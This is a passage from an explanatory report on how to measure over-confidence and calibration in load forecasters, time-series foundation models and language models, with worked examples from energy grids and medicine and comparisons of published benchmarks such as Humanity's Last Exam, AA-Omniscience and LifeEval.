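The term 1[x ≥ y] is 0 below the actual load and 1 from there on. Suppose a forecast gives a probability of one third each to 900, 950 and 1,000 MW, and the load is again 1,050 MW. F is 1/3 from 900 to 950 MW, 2/3 from 950 to 1,000 MW and 1 from 1,000 to 1,050 MW, while 1[x ≥ y] is 0 over this whole range. The CRPS is 50 × 1/9 + 50 × 4/9 + 50 × 1 ≈ 78 MW. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 950 MW would have scored 100 MW.

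The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles, so the extreme percentiles contribute little to it. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) improved the uncertainty estimates in a forecast of French national demand. The CRPS fell by only 1.2%, but the pinball loss fell by 14% at the 1st percentile and 11% at the 99th. An operator who buys reserves against rare peaks would care far more about the improvements at these extremes.

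Both the CRPS and the interval score mix calibration with accuracy and interval width. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a weighted pinball loss, the usual substitute for the CRPS, ranked the old statistical method ARIMA as the best calibrated on blood-glucose data. A direct comparison of percentiles with outcomes showed that it was not. Evaluators measuring over-confidence should therefore report the hit rate and average interval width alongside these scores.

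### How much capacity to schedule

Suppose each megawatt of shortage costs nine times as much as a megawatt of surplus. If p is the chance that the load stays within the scheduled capacity, one more megawatt saves 9 with probability 1 − p and wastes 1 with probability p. It is worth adding while

9(1 − p) > p

which means while p is below 0.9. The operator should therefore schedule to the 90th percentile of the load. (This is lower than the top of a 90% interval, which is the 95th percentile.) The general rule is the shortage cost divided by the sum of both costs, the same fraction as the answering threshold λ/(1 + λ).

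A forecast that is too narrow puts the 90th percentile in the wrong place. Say the forecaster gives a bell-shaped distribution around 950 MW with a 90% interval of 900 to 1,000 MW, but the load really varies twice as much:

| | Narrow forecast | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | 900 to 1,000 MW | 850 to 1,050 MW |
| Actual hit rate | 59% | 90% |
| Capacity scheduled | 989 MW | 1,028 MW |
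| Chance of a shortage | 26% | 10% |
| Average shortage | 9.6 MW | 2.9 MW |
| Average surplus | 49 MW | 81 MW |
| Average cost | 135 | 107 |

The operator believes the chance of a shortage is 10%, but it is actually 26%. The average cost rises by about a quarter. On most days, though, the narrow forecast looks cheaper because it leaves less capacity idle.

If shortage and surplus cost the same, none of this would happen, because the operator would schedule to the median, which is 950 MW under both forecasts.

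### Conventional forecasters

Three kinds of system produce energy forecasts, and results for one are weak evidence about the others. Conventional forecasters are statistical or machine-learning programs that learn from past data on the load they forecast. Time-series foundation models use the architecture of language models but learn from huge collections of numerical series, and can forecast series that were not in their training data. General language models, such as GPT-5.4, take a written question and answer with a range or a probability in text.

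Conventional forecasters can be badly over-confident too. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the power use of a cluster of 448 graphics processors at MIT. LightGBM, a widely used program based on decision trees, produced 90% intervals for three forecast lengths. The correction in the table shifts each percentile based on errors from the previous 14 days, using times with a similar workload when there are enough. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) is a neural network that takes the last 24 hours of data as input.

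| Forecast length | LightGBM | LightGBM, corrected | TCN, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82.4% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| 4 hours | 73.9% | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| 24 hours | 63.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% |

The likely cause is a change in how people used the cluster. In mid-May, the average number of processors in use rose from about 250 to 350, and about 61% of LightGBM's training period came before this rise. Its day-ahead intervals were about half as wide as the TCN's (5.4 kW against 10.9 kW), which is consistent with LightGBM having learned the size of its errors from months when the cluster was less busy.

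The ordinary accuracy score hardly shows over-confidence. LightGBM's average error at 24 hours was 2.84 kW and the TCN's was 2.74 kW, a difference of 4%, but their hit rates differed by 24 points. Applying the correction to the TCN, which didn't need it, widened the day-ahead intervals to 12.6 kW and made the CRPS worse.

Setting a reserve that has to last all day takes more than good intervals for each hour. When Yao and colleagues simulated each hour separately from the TCN's percentiles, the simulated load fluctuated much more than the real load. The resulting reserve was too large, with shortages 3.3% of the time against a target of 10%. Simulations that kept the hour-to-hour pattern of past errors cut the cost by 10.6% for the day-ahead task.

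### Time-series foundation models

In an April 2026 paper, *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge tested five of these models on solar, wind and load in Texas. Without training on Texas data, the models had average day-ahead errors of 7.8% to 14% of peak, which Za'ter and Hodge consider far too high for grid operation. Training on a year of local data cut the error of the best model, Google's TimesFM, from 9.3% to 3.7% for solar and from 7.8% to 2.8% for load.

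They tested the uncertainty estimates only after this local training. The table gives the CRPS as a percentage of nominal value for three of the foundation models and two models that learned from the Texas data alone:

| Model | Solar | Wind | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt (foundation model) | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.72 |
| TimesFM (foundation model) | 2.53 | 2.13 | 1.74 |
| Moirai-L (foundation model) | 3.38 | 3.14 | 2.23 |
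| Temporal Fusion Transformer (Texas only) | 3.18 | 2.30 | 1.76 |
| LSTM, an older neural network (Texas only) | 3.32 | 3.14 | 2.11 |

Chronos-Bolt was best on all three, but Moirai-L did no better than the LSTM. Za'ter and Hodge interpret the low CRPS scores as good calibration, but the scores alone can't show that. The LSTM's average solar error was nearly twice that of Chronos-Bolt, which would raise its CRPS even if its intervals were well calibrated. Their plots of predicted percentiles against outcomes are better evidence. In these plots, the older networks look over-confident, and Chronos-Bolt follows the diagonal closely. Za'ter and Hodge don't report how often outcomes fell inside the predicted intervals, so a utility can't tell how often a 90% interval would miss.

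Adler and colleagues measured the calibration of five foundation models without local training. The gap between forecast percentiles and outcomes was generally about 5 points or less, smaller than for ARIMA and an older neural network, and the models were neither consistently over-confident nor under-confident. The exception was a patent dataset, on which every method had large errors. None of the six datasets came from energy.

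### General language models asked for a range

General language models do worse than their stated percentages in the largest of the interval tests. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, with a searchable archive of articles. No model reached 90%:

| Model | Interval hit rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
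| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain gaps of this size. The models widened their intervals when their estimates were worse, but not enough. They did worst on large numbers. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but most contained fewer than 65% of the answers above 100,000. This matters for energy, where a model may have to answer in kilowatts, megawatts or gigawatt-hours.

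The hit rate also depends on the prompt. When Qin and Andriushchenko left out the instruction to give a 90% interval, GPT-5.4's hit rate fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. A user who asks for "a plausible range" will therefore probably get a narrower range than those measured in the benchmark.

Calculating the interval score on logarithms keeps questions with answers in the billions from outweighing the rest. An evaluator can't do this for electricity prices, because they are sometimes negative and negative numbers have no logarithm.

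Language models give ranges that are too narrow even when they are not forecasting the future. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used estimation questions, which call for a rough calculation of an unknown quantity. Intervals that should have contained 99% of the answers contained 65% on average. Widening the intervals using past errors brought the rate to 99% and cut the interval score by 54%. Much of this over-confidence can therefore be corrected when an evaluator has outcomes to learn from.

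### General language models asked for a probability

Some forecasts predict whether an event will happen, such as a storm causing many power outages. Petridis, Obradovic and Kezunovic (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction*, gave four OpenAI models the weather in a Texas service area and asked for the probability of a high number of outages in the next 3, 6 or 12 hours. A high number was one seen in roughly the worst 5% of periods. They counted a probability of 50% or more as an alarm.

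They report no calibration measure, but their results contain a lower limit on the over-confidence. Every alarm had a stated probability of at least 50%, so about half of the alarms or more should have been right. For the 12-hour forecasts with weather data for the whole period:

| Model | High-outage periods caught | Alarms that were right | Smallest possible overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 14% | 36 points |
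| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 7% | 43 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 41% | 25% | 25 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 20% | 30 points |

From the same figures, GPT-4o's Brier score must be at least about 0.06. Stating 5% every time would have scored 0.047.

The prompt partly explains the over-confidence. It described a high number as "an unusually large spike" but gave neither the cut-off nor the 5% base rate, so the models had to guess how rare the event was. LightGBM's alarms were right only 29% of the time here too, but it was deliberately trained with extra weight on the rare periods, which raises its probabilities.

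The evidence on energy is thin. Petridis and colleagues believe theirs is the first study of its kind, and it covers one utility and four OpenAI models that have since been replaced. QuantSightBench has no energy category. *NSW-EPNews* (2025) describes prompts that give a model a day of electricity prices, news and temperatures and ask for the next day's prices, but the model's confidence can be checked only if the prompt also asks for a range or a probability. A model's hit rate on news questions may not carry over to forecasts of wind output.

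Event-forecasting tests outside energy offer a better design. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) both take questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The market price serves as a human probability estimate for each question. The first paper reports Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for the best human forecasters and 0.12 to 0.18 for markets, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, so a model's forecasts need to be compared with market prices for the same questions at the same time.

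For yes-or-no events, an evaluator should also compare the stated probability of "yes" with how often the event happens, separately for high and low probabilities. If outages occur in 5% of periods, a model that assigns a 5% chance of an outage to every period is well calibrated, but its constant forecast gives no warning of when an outage is more likely.

### Outcomes after the training cut-off

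A language model's training text ends at a cut-off date. Suppose an evaluator asks a model from 2025 to "forecast" electricity demand in Texas for 15 February 2021. Its training text may include reports of that week's winter storm, in which case a narrow interval around the right number could come from memory. The model would then appear well calibrated in the test, but a utility that used it to forecast demand for the next winter could get over-confident intervals.

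The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that some improvements on forecasting benchmarks may come from such contamination. Questions about the future avoid this problem, which is one reason to use forecasting tournaments. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) uses a tournament on the Metaculus website to compare models with people.

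Qin and Andriushchenko used only models with a cut-off before September 2025, news articles up to August 2025 and questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. But the answer to a question can be known long before the question resolves. One of their three sample questions is how much climate finance rich countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments agreed on that figure, 300 billion dollars, in November 2024. Questions like this make the test easier, so hit rates on real forecasts could be lower than the published ones.

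The outage study used outcomes from 2018 to 2023, well within the models' training period. Its prompts left out the date and the place, so the models are unlikely to have recognised particular storms. A more serious leak is that the "weather forecast" in the prompt was the weather that actually occurred, whereas a real forecast would contain errors.

Foundation models for time series can also have been trained on their test data, in this case numbers rather than text. Adler and colleagues mention that two of their five models had trained on one of the six test datasets. The safest test is to store each forecast, with the exact model version, before the outcome occurs. This takes months, and a provider may withdraw the model before there are enough outcomes.

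### What an average hit rate hides

Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the electricity load on 91% of 350 ordinary days and on 65% of 15 days of extreme heat or cold. Its hit rate for the year is 89.9%, almost exactly the 90% it should be, but most of the risk of a blackout is in the 15 extreme days.

In *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, Debnath and Mia (2026) report that the 90% intervals of a conventional LSTM contained 64.7% of outcomes in heatwaves and 67.2% in cold snaps, compared with about 90% for their own model. These figures need caution because the preprint says that models like this LSTM give no indication of uncertainty, yet reports how often the LSTM's intervals contained the outcome. One passage of its literature review is also unintelligible. It is still plausible that the LSTM's intervals were too narrow in extreme weather,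 because a model trained on few heatwaves has few large errors to learn from.

Errors can also cancel across the hours of a forecast. If 90% intervals contain 98% of outcomes in the first 12 hours and 82% in the next 12, the average is exactly 90%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that pooling all the hours can make the calibration error look smaller but never larger. It recommends calculating the error for each hour ahead, and separately for high and low predicted values. In the paper's tests, correcting the forecasts with isotonic regression, fitted on the earliest 20% of the data, improved them for 62% of the combinations of model and dataset.

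Evaluators therefore need a separate hit rate for days with extreme conditions, and they must choose those days using information available beforehand, such as a temperature forecast. If they pick days on which the load turned out to be extreme, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem over-confident, because days when the load far exceeded the forecast are more likely to be picked. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem because they sort their forecasts by the workload when each forecast was made.

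Extreme days may provide few independent cases, since 15 of them can come from only three heatwaves. Some studies also leave out the worst events. Petridis and colleagues excluded February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri left millions without power for days, so their results don't cover the kind of week a Texas utility most needs to be warned about.

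## How domain tests differ from general benchmarks

A general benchmark tests a model on questions from many subjects, and its overall result depends on how many of those questions are hard. This can mislead a hospital or a grid operator, because people tend to want a second opinion on their hard cases. A good overall result can hide failures on those cases, just as a forecaster's good hit rate for the year can hide failures on extreme days.

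### What general benchmarks report

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions by experts in mathematics, science and the humanities. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a calibration error next to most of the accuracy scores. This is a root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE:

RMS calibration error = √(Σ (n_b/N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)²)

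Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The 100 invented diagnoses from earlier sections have an ECE of 0.15 and an RMS error of 0.16.

In November 2026, the most accurate model on the list gets 54.8% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 39 points. The second gets 46.5% right with an error of only 20. The third, which the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gets 46.4% right with an error of 51. That is only slightly better than the 54 it would have with the same accuracy and 100% stated confidence in every answer.

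When the exam was new, Scale Labs observed calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. Much of the improvement since then could come from accuracy alone. If a model always states 100% confidence, raising its accuracy from 8% to 46% lowers its calibration error from 92 to 54 points. The second model's average confidence, by contrast, is at most about 67%, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the RMS error.

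The choice of questions also raises the error, because the organisers considered a short-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam made up of those 100 questions, the same model would be 90% confident and never right. The organisers did not use newer models to select questions, but models tend to fail on the same questions, so some of this effect probably remains. The published errors are therefore a poor estimate of over-confidence on questions not chosen for their difficulty.

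*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer (a penalty λ of 1) and scores 0 if it declines to answer. The total runs from −100 to 100. The score measures whether the model answers when it should, and doesn't use a confidence value.

Leading models scored only slightly above zero on AA-Omniscience when it came out in November 2025, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it. A year later, models score much higher on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though it leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

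The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of these models got their scores, and what they would score at a higher penalty:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly correct | 37% | 10% |
| Score at a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score at a penalty of 9 | about 18 | about −130 |

The two models are eight points apart on the leaderboard. For a hospital that wants a model to answer only when it is 90% sure, one is useful and the other is far worse than using no model, at least on questions like these.

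Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. A model that declines every question gets a perfect 0%. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest listed rate, 1%, ahead of much larger models. The rate doesn't penalize a model for declining questions it could have answered correctly, so it is a poor guide to usefulness unless accuracy appears next to it.

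ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, scores the confidence that models state in their answers. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions are split equally among four types: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recalling a specific word from a book, and facts that the model has no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, which is what they would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst, at 0.367. It was severely over-confident about spatial questions and word recall but slightly under-confident about the unknowable facts.

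### Confidence falls too slowly as questions get harder

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models were over-confident overall, with average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. But all except one small Llama model were under-confident on an easy set of science questions and on reading questions from a US college entrance exam. The models were over-confident on logic puzzles from the law school entrance exam, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%.

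Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be over-confident on hard questions and under-confident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Comparing a model's results on different exams gives only weak evidence of the same effect, because the exams differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

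US life tables give the true probability. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years,

true probability = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for ages i from k − r to k + r

Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The evaluator can therefore compare each stated confidence with an exact probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

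| Margin | Average confidence | True probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points over-confident |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 11.5 points under-confident |

Between the two margins, the true probability rises by 82 points but confidence rises by only 46, a difference large enough to produce both errors. The models lowered their confidence on harder questions, but not by enough.

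LifeEval also uses life tables to set the difficulty of its questions before any model answers them. It therefore avoids the problem with Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers picked questions that models had got wrong.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models. The last row of the next table shows how quickly over-confidence grew with difficulty. A value of 1 means confidence stayed about the same as the questions got harder, and 0 means it fell as fast as the true probability.

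| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| True probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Growth of over-confidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The results behind these averages range from 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to nearly 1 for Claude Haiku 3. All 11 models are from 2025 or earlier, and many newer models reason before answering, so the averages may overstate the problem today. But the effect could be larger in diagnosis than on LifeEval, because LifeEval's questions show how difficult they are, for example by specifying a margin of one year, while a patient's history doesn't indicate that the case is unusual.

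*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern on other tasks. It compared average confidence with accuracy for 12 models on a standard and a hard set of tasks, and the gap was larger on the hard set for every model. For the GPT model, it rose from 11 to 37 points. The Claude model was under-confident by 2.5 points on the standard tasks and over-confident by 20 on the hard ones, so testing it only on standard tasks would not have revealed its over-confidence.

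### How the share of hard cases changes the gap

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on easy cases and gets 95% of them right. On hard cases it states 75% and gets 55% right. It is therefore under-confident by 5 points on easy cases and over-confident by 20 on hard ones. If h is the share of hard cases,

signed gap = (1 − h) × (−5) + h × 20 = 25h − 5

Nothing about the model changes in the following table except the cases it receives:

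| Share of hard cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 95% | −5 points | 0.05 |
| 20% | 87% | 87% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 81% | 71% | 10 points | 0.14 |
| 100% | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 0.20 |

On a benchmark where 20% of cases are hard, the model's average confidence would match its accuracy exactly. In a specialist clinic where 60% of cases are hard, the same model would be 10 points over-confident. If the clinic's doctors handled the easy cases themselves and consulted the model only about the rest, the gap would be 20 points. A control room has the same problem if its engineers recognise most alarms at once and ask the model only about unfamiliar combinations.

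ECE detects the problem in this example because the model's confidence differs between easy and hard cases. If its confidence were 87% for every case, both the signed gap and ECE would be zero on the benchmark, even though the model would be 32 points over-confident on hard cases. Temperature scaling fitted on the benchmark would not help, because average confidence already matches accuracy there. The best temperature would be 1, which leaves the confidences unchanged.

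A hospital that knows the gap for each kind of case can put its own share of hard cases into the formula. This works only if its hard cases resemble the benchmark's. That is doubtful for referred patients, because another doctor could not diagnose them, and the features that misled the doctor may also mislead the model. The hospital also has to define "hard" without looking at the model's answers, for example as any case referred by a general practitioner.

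### Specialties and question types

Cases differ in clinical field and question type as well as difficulty. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 clinical fields and sorted the questions into types such as diagnosis, treatment and procedure. Their main confidence measure was the entropy of the options chosen in ten runs.

Their results confirm that the best model can differ depending on whether it is judged by accuracy, calibration or discrimination. In obstetrics and gynaecology, Llama-3.2-3B got only 51% of the questions right, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers better than that of any larger model in the comparison. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, at 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, at 85%, had a better Brier score. Higher accuracy normally improves the Brier score, so accuracy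 can't explain this difference. However, the difference is only borderline significant and is one of many comparisons.

Question type mattered too. On questions about procedures, OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, had the highest accuracy (71.5%) but the worst calibration and discrimination. A surgical department that chose it for its accuracy would get the least reliable confidence estimates on the questions it asks most.

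In these comparisons, Testoni and Calixto average ECE and the Brier score into a single calibration figure. The Brier score depends on accuracy, so a field with harder questions tends to look worse calibrated even if confidence matches accuracy as well there as in other fields. Boie and colleagues, who reported ECE alone, also found large differences between specialties, so the Brier score's dependence on accuracy is unlikely to explain all of the variation.

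*Mind the Gap* contains a further test that avoids the problem. A method called conformal prediction gives a set of options instead of one answer, and the set should contain the correct option 90% of the time:

| Model | All six common specialties | Lowest specialty | Highest specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 86.2% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 83.3% | 89.7% |

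OpenBioLLM-70B meets the target on average but not in infectious diseases, its lowest specialty. Its 86.2% there is based on only 145 questions, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 91%, so chance could explain the shortfall. Llama-3.1-70B's overall result is based on 870 questions and is clearly too low. Measuring over-confidence in each specialty takes far more cases than measuring it for medicine as a whole.

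Less common subjects were not always harder. Llama-3.1-70B answered 75% to 85% of questions correctly in the six common specialties, but 87% to 93% in four of the five less common fields, such as clinical psychology and biomedical engineering. The questions in those fields may have been easier. A hospital therefore can't assume that over-confidence will be worst in its smallest departments, and has to check the rare and difficult cases within each one.

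### From an exam to a ward or control room

An exam question usually contains every fact needed to answer it, while a doctor may have to decide with incomplete information, such as before a scan is ready. Suppose a missing scan lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to 60%, but its confidence falls only from 85% to 80%. The model's confidence matches its accuracy on the exam but exceeds it by 20 points on the ward. ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions come closest to testing this, but they ask about facts the model cannot know, whereas a medical evaluation needs to test whether confidence falls when one decisive finding is missing.

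A multiple-choice test can hide over-confidence, as the lower scores on open questions in EPRI's power-sector test suggest. On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing can state 25% confidence and be well calibrated. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis gives no options, so a blind guess is almost never right. The models in *Mind the Gap* wrote out their reasoning but still chose from four options, which Testoni and Calixto list as a limitation.

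Wrong reference answers make over-confidence look worse. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. If 30% were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with 95% confidence would score 70% and appear 25 points over-confident. The exam's team partly replicated the finding and has since released a corrected, regularly updated version. Medical references can have similar faults, as the audit of MedSafe-Dx showed. LifeEval avoids them because nobody has to judge the right probability.

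The general benchmarks described here count all wrong answers equally, but some medical tests label the errors that could injure a patient. If dangerous mistakes occur mostly in hard cases, where confidence is also most inflated, an average over all questions understates the risk.

A domain test should include an expert baseline, because a low score is hard to interpret without knowing how well specialists do on the same cases. If specialists diagnose only 58% of a set of difficult scans correctly, a model that diagnoses 55% correctly is almost as accurate as they are, and its main fault is its stated confidence of 75%. ConfidenceBench's human baseline is a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right with a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models' 0.103. One person without relevant expertise can't substitute for a panel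 of radiologists. The panel should also state its confidence, because people show the hard-easy effect too and may be just as over-confident about difficult scans.

In diagnosis, a specialist can take a case that the model refuses, but AA-Omniscience gives every refusal the same score regardless of who takes the case next. Specialists are also less accurate on hard cases. In an earlier example, with a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer and a deduction of 1 point for a referral, a model had to be more than 85% likely to be right before answering, because the specialist was right 95% of the time. If the specialist is right on only about 75% of hard cases, the threshold for those cases falls to 65%. A model with a 70% chance of being right should then refer an easy case but answer a hard one. An evaluator who applied the specialist's average accuracy to every case would set the wrong threshold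 for both.

### Where general benchmarks are better

General benchmarks cover more models and keep up with new ones. Artificial Analysis had results for 86 models when it released the new version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Domain studies often cover ten models or fewer, and developers may have replaced those models by the time the results appear. A hospital choosing a model now may find no medical calibration results for any of its candidates. General benchmarks also have gaps. For example, Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam but no calibration error.

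General benchmarks also have more questions than domain tests, which matters most when measuring over-confidence on hard questions. If 20% of cases are hard, a medical test with 200 cases contains 40 hard ones. An accuracy of 55% on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points, which makes a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy difficult to measure. A general benchmark with 2,500 questions and the same share of hard ones has 500 of them, which reduces the margin to about 4 points.

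A large question set also lets the organisers check for memorised answers. Artificial Analysis compared the 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points, so exposure to the public questions had little effect on the results.

Repeating a general test is easy because a program can grade short answers, while a specialist may have to read a free-text diagnosis. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models repeatedly on 544 simple prompts, in groups of four related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get a whole group right. Evaluators could use repeated runs like these to calculate sampling agreement with almost no extra work.

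Benchmark organisers could make their results more useful to hospitals and utilities by publishing them question by question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* already does this for 19 models and 1,792 questions, although only 39% of the model-question pairs have a result. An evaluator could use these data to separate easy questions from hard ones, using one group of models to set the difficulty and another to measure accuracy. But the data only show whether each answer was right, and the evaluator would also need each model's stated confidence to recalculate the confidence gap for a clinic with 60% hard cases.
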